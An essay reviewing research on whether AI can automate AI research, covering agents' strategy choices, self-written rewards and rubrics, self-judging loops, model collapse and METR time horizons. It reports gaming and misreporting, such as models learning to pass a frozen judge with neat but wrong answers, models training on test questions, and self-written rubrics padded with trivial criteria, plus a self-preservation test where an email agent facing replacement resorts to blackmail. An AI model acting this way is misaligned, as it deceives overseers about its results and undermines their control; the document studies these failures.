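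On Tian and Narayanan's scale of problem formulation, though, the proofs are only F-0, because people supplied the exact statement to prove. Scientific American described a case in which a graduate student and a pair of professors submitted separate papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both papers credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The case suggests that much may now depend on the statement, since several people who know which question to ask may be able to get the answer from the same model.

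In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. It used to be a good proxy because a mathematician could hardly settle a famous conjecture without learning something that helped with other problems. But AI can produce a proof without anyone learning much from it.

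The complaint applies less directly to AI research, where a faster training method is useful even if nobody knows why it works. But knowing why a method works also helps researchers decide what to try next. If they keep improving the score without learning why, they will have less basis for choosing new experiments when it stops rising.

### Agents seldom abandon an approach

When a proof attempt fails, the prover has no result and has to try something else. In most AI research, a mediocre approach still produces small gains, so an agent can keep adjusting it until time runs out.

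Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They analysed 1,338 attempts by AI agents at post-training, the later stage of training in which a model that only continues text becomes good at particular tasks. Each agent had ten hours and one high-end chip to raise a small model's score on a benchmark.

The researchers separated strategy from execution. Strategy meant the type of training, the source of the data and the order of the stages. Execution meant everything else, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings. An agent that never changes its strategy can fall short in two ways:

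total shortfall = (best possible score − best score with its strategy) + (best score with its strategy − its actual score)

Suppose the best possible score is 90, the agent's strategy could reach at most 75, and the agent gets 65. Better execution can recover up to 10 of the 25 missing points, but recovering the other 15 requires a better strategy.

Agents changed strategy between one training run and the next in 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. Their first choice also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's parameters to imitate example answers, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set of parameters, even on the same benchmarks. (Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which seems generous, since about a third of the attempts never launched a training run that the researchers could verify.)

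The 2.1% figure does not prove that the agents were making a mistake, because someone who starts with the right strategy should keep it. The study also doesn't show how often human researchers would have switched in ten hours. But the agents rarely switched even on a set of competition mathematics problems where their scores stayed close to zero.

A second set of experiments, with Claude Opus 4.6, gives better evidence. The researchers gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that commented on its results. With this help it closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and the official trained version, up from 49%. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On a coding benchmark, the journal showed that the current method had stopped helping. The second agent kept suggesting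 reinforcement learning instead, and the first agent wrote a program for it but never ran it.

Human advice before training only changed which strategy the agent stuck to. Advice midway through a run worked better. Lim and colleagues copied a run at its halfway point, told the copy to switch to a particular strategy, and compared it with the original run, which continued without advice. The copy did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it carried on as before every time.

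A single message from a person during the run helped the agent, which could carry out the better strategy once told to. Turing Post wrote in its summary of the study that human guidance did not solve the problem, but that is true only of the guidance given before training.

The copied runs are limited evidence because there was only one comparison per benchmark, and the researchers chose both when to switch and the new strategy, so they may have chosen well. All the controlled experiments used one small model. The researchers left out newer Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, because in early trials the models' results varied too much or the models trained on the test questions. A stronger model might change course more readily.

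Other experiments support the same conclusion, though. Wen and colleagues' agents needed separate directions to avoid converging on the same ideas. In Prime Intellect's contest, agents sometimes misjudged when to give up on an approach. The one running GPT-5.5 could spend hours adjusting the same few settings, and the agents dropped some promising methods too early because they judged them without first readjusting basic settings. They also tended to add components without testing whether the old ones still helped.

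Lim and colleagues suggest having agents decide whether to continue or switch as a separate step after every test, and training them on pairs of copied runs like those in the study. Each pair shows which choice led to the higher score from the same starting point. This would turn part of research taste into a well-specified task, the kind these systems have improved at fastest.

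## Can AI systems write their own objectives and judge their own results?

People wrote the score in nearly every experiment in the last section. But an AI has been able to write its own objective, or "value function", since at least 2023, when the language model GPT-4 wrote rewards that usually trained simulated robots better than experts' rewards did. Some critics deny this and conclude that people will always have to write the score. In the GPT-4 experiment, people did still write the score used to choose the best of the hundreds of rewards the model wrote for each task.

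### A reward written by GPT-4

Rewards for reinforcement learning are hard to write. Suppose a robot hand has to turn an object to a given position and gets a reward only when it succeeds. At first it moves at random and almost never succeeds, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for getting closer, and finding a good balance among these rewards takes a lot of trial and error.

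Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to GPT-4. They cite a poll in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not as good as they could be. The method has six steps:

1. People supply a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each a short program.
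3. For each one, a standard learning algorithm trains a controller to get as much of that reward as it can.
4. A separate "fitness function", F, scores the trained controllers. In 20 of the 29 tasks, F only records whether the robot succeeded.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its F score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.
6. After five rounds, the program keeps the reward with the highest F.

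Ma and colleagues ran this five times per task, which makes 400 rewards for each. In one example, a hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the reward ends up as

reward = 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

Alignment is highest when the object is in the target orientation, and closeness is highest when a fingertip is right at the object. An earlier version had no spin penalty and added the plain distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. The later version fixed this, but its spin penalty is also odd, because it is largest when the object turns just above a speed limit and nearly vanishes when the object spins fast. GPT-4 only had to write a reward that produced a controller with a high F, even if the reward itself didn't make sense.

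The reward functions GPT-4 wrote beat the experts' on 83% of the tasks. The test was fair because the experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings suited the experts' reward functions.

GPT-4 was still at level 2 in the earlier table of research work, though. It wrote the objective that each controller trained on, but the benchmark's makers had defined success by writing F. F was the outer objective, the fixed standard used to select among the objectives GPT-4 wrote.

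### A learning rule that nobody wrote

The engineer in the spam filter example chose the loss as well as the goal. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that finds its own loss. A second neural network, the "meta-network", takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent learns from. The meta-network starts with random settings, so at first its agents learn nothing useful. Hundreds of agents play different games, all learning from the same meta-network. The system estimates how well they are doing and works out which change to the meta-network would make them do better. It then makes that change, so the meta-network is trained by gradient descent, just as the agents are.

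The first version of the rule was discovered using 57 Atari games. It then trained agents on games not used in the search, and the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks. A later version, discovered using 103 environments, performed better.

This result bears on value functions in the textbook sense. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to them. The agents in the new system make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions had come to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. So a machine can find useful things to predict that textbooks don't describe.

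The outer objective was the agents' performance in the games, and people had chosen the games.

### Models that mark their own work

Unlike an Atari game, an essay or a research plan doesn't come with a score. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, developers used simple rules, such as whether the final answer was correct, to reward the model on mathematics and code, but they used other models as judges for general questions.

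A judge usually does better with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Models can write rubrics too, and replace ones that stop working. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that every answer gets the same low score, so it trains the rubric writer alongside the model being scored. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a small example of a model replacing a measure that had stopped working. New rubrics are written by comparing the trained model's current answers with one another. When that model began to put irrelevant code in its reports, the new rubrics penalised this, and it did so less often.

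*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own grading criteria can raise its reward by writing a few trivial ones. Two methods use an outside standard as a check. *Think-with-Rubrics* also scores each answer against a "golden" rubric that the model did not write, and *MetaRubric* (2026) compares revised rubrics with fixed judgments from a panel that has not seen the revision.

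Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, left much more to the model. They wanted to improve its behaviour in situations its safety training had not covered, where there is no simple test of success. They gave it a document about how it should behave, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, along with 12 subject areas and three kinds of threat. The model then wrote over 14,000 test questions in pairs, with the two in each pair differing in one important fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action. It wrote the rubrics, threw out questions it found too easy, graded its own answers and trained on the best ones.

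The researchers checked the result with tests that other people had written. In one, where an email agent about to be replaced can resort to blackmail or worse, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a test of harmful requests, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. When a variant of the training rewarded agreement with the document but left out the specific rubrics, the harm score rose to 26.7, which the researchers would not have seen from the model's own grades.

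### The regress

Each of these systems used a further standard to select the machine-written objective. A critic can argue from this that no machine ever fully sets its own objectives. If a machine also wrote the further standard, something else must have selected it, and this chain either goes on forever or stops at a standard the machine did not write.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an unusually visible chain. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted it to write proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't read. They began with a generator, which writes the proof, and a verifier, which lists the faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier trained on the reward

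1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|

This meant the verifier could give the right score for an invented reason, so the team added a meta-verifier to check whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The meta-verifier learned from reports that mathematicians had scored using a rubric the team wrote.

The chain of checks could stop at the meta-verifier because each check was easier than the work it checked. Confirming that line 12 of a proof divides by zero takes less skill than spotting it, and spotting it takes less skill than writing a correct proof. In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without help from mathematicians. The system ran the verifier on each proof many times and accepted a reported fault if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. Human experts gave the finished model 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition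 in which the best human score was 90.

Repeated checks help only with faults that the verifier can sometimes see. If one check finds a certain fault a tenth of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is

0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001

If the verifier can never see the fault, a million checks will miss it too.

So the regress is real, but it proves too much. A scientist may value an experiment because it would settle a dispute, and care about the dispute because of her training, her colleagues and her curiosity. She didn't choose her curiosity by applying some earlier standard of her own. Evolution, upbringing and other people supplied the standards she started with, and she has revised them using other standards that also came from somewhere. If that disqualifies a machine from setting objectives, nobody has ever set one. (The Gödel machine is in a similar position, since it can change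 its utility function only if the old one approves.)

People still differ in practice from a loop that has a single number to raise. They have many standards that partly conflict, so they can use one to notice when another is going wrong. A researcher whose benchmark score keeps rising while the model seems no more useful will start to suspect the benchmark, but the loop has no other standard to check its number against.

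A system may judge its own results better when it can check one score against another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, its changes were pushing its development score to new records without moving the external score it was supposed to raise. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a change. It finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. The system corrected its own measure of success, but it did so by checking that measure against a goal people had set.

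Whether an intelligence explosion is plausible depends on how often people have to step in. DeepSeek's mathematicians did most of their work early, and then the loop ran without them. Nobody has shown that a few thousand expert judgments of research proposals would be enough to start a similar loop for research taste.

### Which evaluators support improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs. They sorted the evaluators in these papers into four kinds, from most to least reliable. The last column below draws partly on the failures they describe.

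| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Covers few tasks, because everything must be in a formal language |
| Execution | Running a program's tests | A faulty program can pass |
| Learned judge | A model that scores essays | Is only as good as its own judgment, and other models can learn to exploit it |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its answer | Can reward confident mistakes |

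Chen, Wang and Qu find that systems have improved themselves most where they had strong evaluators. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on running and scoring programs. Language models that revise their reasoning with no outside information mostly fail to correct it, and sometimes make it worse. Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law".

Part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure improvement. If nobody can reliably tell good research proposals from bad ones, it is hard to show that a system has got better at writing them, even if it has. DeepSeekMath-V2 and SIGMA also did well with evaluators from the lower half of the table, and people confirmed the gains by other means. The ordering is probably a better guide to how long a loop can safely run without an outside check than to whether it can improve anything.

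Different parts of AI research belong in different rows. Training speed and loss on new text belong in the execution row, but whether an idea deserves a month of a laboratory's compute is, at best, something a learned judge can assess.

### Convincing mistakes

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Small Qwen models answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained to produce more of the answers they had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers as a separate check.

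The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In this self-confirming loop, the maker and the judge share the same errors, so the loop's records show steady progress when there is none. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, and accuracy rose slightly while the judge's pass rate hardly changed in comparison.

The experiment also shows a model gaming its score. To isolate this effect, Zhou froze the judge. One frozen judge accepted 44% of a model's wrong answers before the training and 93% afterwards, although the model gave about as many wrong answers as before. The later wrong answers were shorter, no more elaborate, and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

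Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem. A panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. All three judges responded to how plausible an answer looked.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer before giving a verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, because the answer in front of it influenced its working. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. When this kind of judge provided the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero.

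That repair works only if the judge can usually solve the problem itself, which may not be the case in new research. Zhou also shows that the pass rate can't exceed true accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. The gap is at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but it can reach 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. Self-judgment is therefore riskiest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where an intelligence explosion would need progress.

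These were small models, and Zhou limited their reasoning to keep their accuracy low. With normal reasoning, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

### Loss of diversity

A model that trains on its own output can lose whatever is rare in it. Suppose one document in 1,000 discusses a certain method, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 documents written by the last. The chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the method is

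0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the method will be missing from the training documents for the next model and every later one. Other rare items disappear the same way, one after another, and common ones take their place. Researchers call this model collapse. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

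A related narrowing occurs without training. In the Mirror Loop study, which the survey also describes, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount they changed each round fell by 55% as they increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the changes larger again.

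Developers can avoid collapse by mixing in fresh data from people, experiments or proof checkers. The lost method can come back if even a few new documents mention it. Chen, Wang and Qu say that nobody has established how little outside information is enough. That minimum affects how far people could withdraw, but the information doesn't have to come from people, because an AI system that runs experiments gets results it did not write.

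### Improvement by luck

A loop can also appear to improve when nothing in it is biased and nobody is cheating. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what would happen if a system tested 99 changes that made no difference at all, with some random error in each score, and kept every change that beat the best score so far. On average it would keep

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

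of them, and with normally distributed errors the final score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. The improvement would disappear on a new test.

By the same formula, about 6 changes in 700 tries would look like improvements by luck. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in about 700 tries, and they also helped on a larger model, so luck doesn't explain his result.

An intelligence explosion requires systems to become better at improving systems, which is harder still to show. A later version of the improver may achieve more only because it starts from a system that is easier to improve. The clean test is to give the old and new improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compare their gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 26 claimed a better improver, but only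 4 ran this test. The new improver did better in three of the four, and the fourth had mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the three, the old improver added 4.9 points and the new one added 7.2.

That is evidence for the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument, but it covers very few systems and doesn't show that the gains keep growing. Showing that would take a series of such tests.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and in 8 of those no fixed outside reference governed the changes. If both the system and its test change, a rising score could come from either change. Both counts are approximate because an AI assistant did most of the classifying, and in a sample it disagreed with the final human-checked codes about a fifth of the time.

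### Choosing what deserves checking

Anthropic says that people are still better than its models at setting the direction of research. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that the lack of a good evaluator explains only half of this gap. They split direction-setting into two jobs. The first is to evaluate whether a proposed direction is sound and worth the resources. Researchers can test a model on this by comparing its judgments with those of expert reviewers. The second is to decide which questions to consider in the first place, and to notice when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering.

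A better evaluator does not help a system choose its questions, because every evaluator in Chen, Wang and Qu's ordering takes the question as given. A loop with a perfect proof checker could spend years producing valid proofs of theorems that nobody needs. They call this "frame lock-in" and consider it harder to detect than the other failures, since nothing the loop measures would look wrong.

A loop with only one objective cannot detect when that objective has stopped being useful, but a derived problem can be checked against the larger goal it serves. Suppose an AI system works on faster training code in order to build a better researcher. If the code gets faster but the researcher doesn't improve, the system can tell that code speed is no longer the right problem to work on. A-Evolve-Training caught its misleading development score in much the same way. The check may come late, because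 the larger goal takes more time and resources to measure, and it is unavailable for the outermost goal, which serves no larger one.

An experimenter could test for this by giving a system a deliberately outdated objective and scoring it on whether it notices, not on how well it optimises. The experimenter could also measure how often a system drops a line of work while its score is still rising and later turns out to have been right. In July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu wrote that the first test could be built with existing methods, but that nobody had built it.

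## Can AI systems find and choose research problems?

Even with a perfect evaluator, a system or a person still has to work out which questions to ask. AI systems can already invent their own problems if a computer can check the answers, and they can propose research questions that experts rate highly as written proposals. They are worse at picking the questions that turn out to be worth months of work.

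### A model that sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on problems that the models wrote themselves. Each problem is built from a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might sort a list of numbers and add the two smallest, so that the input 5, 1, 4 gives the output 5. Hiding one of the parts makes an exercise, and there are three kinds:

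| Kind | What the model sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 5, 1, 4 | The output, 5 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 5 | Any input that gives 5, such as 2, 3 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on inputs it hasn't seen |

One model both sets the exercises and solves them. A round of training goes like this:

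1. The model looks at a few earlier exercises and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different. (For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.)
2. Python, the programming language, runs the program. The system keeps the exercise only if the program returns something without an error, uses none of a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output twice.
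3. The model tries to solve the exercise several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. As solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As setter, it gets a reward that depends on p, the share of attempts that succeeded:

reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in both roles.

Suppose the model attempts each exercise eight times. If it solves an exercise every time or never, the setter gets no reward. If it succeeds four times, the setter gets 0.5, and if it succeeds once, 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for exercises that the model can only just solve. As the model improves, the old exercises stop earning a reward and the setter has to write harder ones, so nobody has to replace tests by hand when they become too easy.

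The formula can also reward useless exercises, though. For example, a program could scramble its input with fifty lines of pointless arithmetic and return a number from 1 to 8. A solver that guessed would be right about one time in eight, so the setter would receive close to the maximum reward even though the solver would learn nothing.

Zhao and colleagues gave the system a single starting program, which returned its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on outside coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 1.8 points lower overall. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

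"Zero data" means that people supplied no extra problems. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code before the experiment, which is presumably where their ideas for programs came from.

The model also got little benefit from learning to write exercises. Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them, while it went on writing them with whatever skill it already had. In the version they used for this test, the average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Variety mattered more, since the model's mathematics average fell by about 5 points when it could no longer see earlier exercises and avoid repeating them.

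### Questions that have no answer key

The system can pose only problems that Python can answer. It could ask whether every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes, because a short program can check each one. Goldbach's conjecture, which makes the same claim about every even number from 4 up, is out of reach because no program can finish checking them all. The system also rejects programs whose output varies from run to run. And a question like "can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one?" can't be turned into a program until somebody decides how to measure supervision. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people chose that measure before the agents started.

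The formula also doesn't measure whether an exercise matters. A puzzle about adding the two smallest numbers scores as high as a step towards a better training method if the model finds them equally hard. In a narrow sense the model is doing level 4 work, as defined in the first section, because it decides which problems are worth solving, but people defined "worth solving" as "hard enough to learn from".

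Other systems each loosen one of these limits. Zhao and colleagues mention Minimo (2024), which trains one agent to write mathematical conjectures and another to prove them. This is closer to research because a conjecture doesn't come with an answer. But a formal system contains endless conjectures that are hard, provable and of no interest to anyone. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, addresses a similar problem: an agent that looks for tasks it can learn from will find endless trivial variations on the same task. OMNI therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. This works to the extent that human writing already contains that judgement, so it is less likely to help with a question that nobody has thought about.

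### Papers written by machines

Research questions are a harder test because no program can confirm that one was worth asking. *The AI Scientist* (2024), from Sakana AI and university researchers, describes a system that proposes an idea, searches the literature to see whether it is new, runs experiments with code that people supplied, and writes a paper. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) and found that coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail. The novelty check was also poor and labeled well-known techniques as new.

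The second version no longer needed the starting code. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper got an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Later that year, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, was accepted to the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, which is harder to get into than a workshop.

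These acceptances show that an AI system can get from a broad theme to a competent paper, but they show much less about whether it can choose good problems. Sakana's staff picked the three papers from a larger batch. The workshop invited papers about ideas that had not worked, and the one it accepted reported such an idea, so it didn't need a promising question. Reviewers also mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new. It usually takes years to learn whether a question was worth the time, as other people build on the answer or ignore it.

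### Good ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write a research proposal, and had a language model write proposals on the same seven topics. Seventy-nine reviewers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored them without knowing which came from the model. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

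The comparison probably favored the model, because most of the researchers thought up an idea for the study rather than submitting one of their best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model wrote for each topic were distinct, so running it for longer would mostly have produced repeats.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas were any good, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the machine. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored. After the ideas were carried out, scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas ended up ahead on several of these measures, although with 43 projects this could be due to chance.

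A research proposal can sound good before anyone tries it because it can leave out practical problems, such as a baseline that already does the job or human ratings that would cost more than the rest of the project. These problems appear when someone carries the proposal out. An experienced researcher has met them before and tends to propose projects that hold up in practice, whereas the model had been trained on thousands of proposals but had never carried one out. A self-improvement loop that chose projects by how good they sounded would therefore choose too many of the wrong ones, and the mistakes would become clear only after money had been spent on the experiments.

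Both studies generated their AI ideas with a model released in 2024. Today's models are far stronger, and Anthropic says its staff now have many more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. If ideas are plentiful, choosing between them becomes the scarce skill.

### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic has tested a small version of that skill. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended question, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher went in a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the tested model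 had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that AI now has better research judgement than the researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and each picks a good next step 70% of the time, independently of the other. A judge prefers the better choice, and picks at random if both are good or both are bad. Across all moments, each wins half the time. If we keep only the moments where the researcher chose badly, the model wins the 70% where it chose well and half of the other 30%, which makes 85%. With the same abilities, the model wins just 35% of the moments where the researcher chose well.

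Anthropic ran the opposite selection too. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. We can put the two results together. If detours make up a fraction f of all the decisions in a session and strong moves make up the rest, a model with these win rates beats the researcher overall in

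0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

of cases. This reaches one half only when f is about 0.68. Anthropic's researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions for such a model to be the better guide, which seems unlikely. At 20% the model would win 29% of the time.

The rise from 51% to 64%, or 17 more wins out of 129, is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments. If the two results were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in thirty.

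The judge's verdicts may also be unreliable. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for bias, and they rule out the possibility that the Claude judge simply prefers whatever Claude suggests. But the judge may still respond to how convincing a suggestion sounds, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did, and newer models may just be more convincing. The judge also knew what happened after the researcher's choice, whereas nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so it could never visibly fail. The studies by Si and colleagues show how much difference carrying out an idea can make. A stronger test would copy the session at the decisive moment, follow both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion, and compare what each one found.

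Even then, it would be a test of level 2 work, because someone had already noticed that the benchmark score was poor and decided that finding out why was worth a day. Anthropic points out that day-to-day research is largely a chain of these next-step decisions, but a chain of good decisions can still lead to the answer to an unimportant question.

### METR's November update

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has the same shape as the spam filter's, and can be written as

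chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. So a model with a horizon of 40 hours does about half of the 40-hour tasks. If b is 1, it does 80% of the 10-hour tasks and 20% of the 160-hour ones. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself takes.

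On METR's original tasks, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Progress then got faster. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old doubling time of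 seven months.

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, allows for uncertainty in METR's human times, which leave out failed attempts and in some cases rest on only a few people or on an estimate. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times have a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But at the current pace, models make that much progress in about four months, so even an error this large would make little difference to when a model reaches a given horizon.

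A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research, since METR can score only tasks with a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of the METR trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap was widening, and real work was not just following the same trend 18 months late.

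Five months is a short time, and people may assign harder tasks as models improve, which would hold the internal figure down. Still, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

### What METR's staff thought of the models' ideas

In its update, METR also tried to measure judgement. In one task, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is level 3 work, writing the score, and METR's staff are good judges of it because it is their job. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

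Press accounts of the evaluation task seem to contradict each other. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. But it also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and the models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar". Faisal's article claims that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

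Neither article defines the bar, but both ratings can be right if they measure different things. "Above the bar" sounds like a grade for the quality of the design, while "useful" is about whether METR would want to build and run it. A competent design can still measure something that METR already measures, or something that no longer matters. On this interpretation, "not useful" describes what METR could do with the models' designs now, and "borderline" describes how far the models have come in a year. Two readers could also disagree about whether a borderline design passes.

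That gap would also fit the pattern in the ideation studies, where proposals that looked good were less useful to the people who had to work with them. The gap matters for an intelligence explosion because a self-improving system whose tests are only nearly good enough still needs someone to reject the bad ones.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A jump from "clearly below" to "borderline" can't be used to forecast progress the way a doubling time can, because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are or what comes after them.

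### Can training teach taste?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues this at greater length in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026). He says people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though he allows that research taste may be improving more slowly than most.

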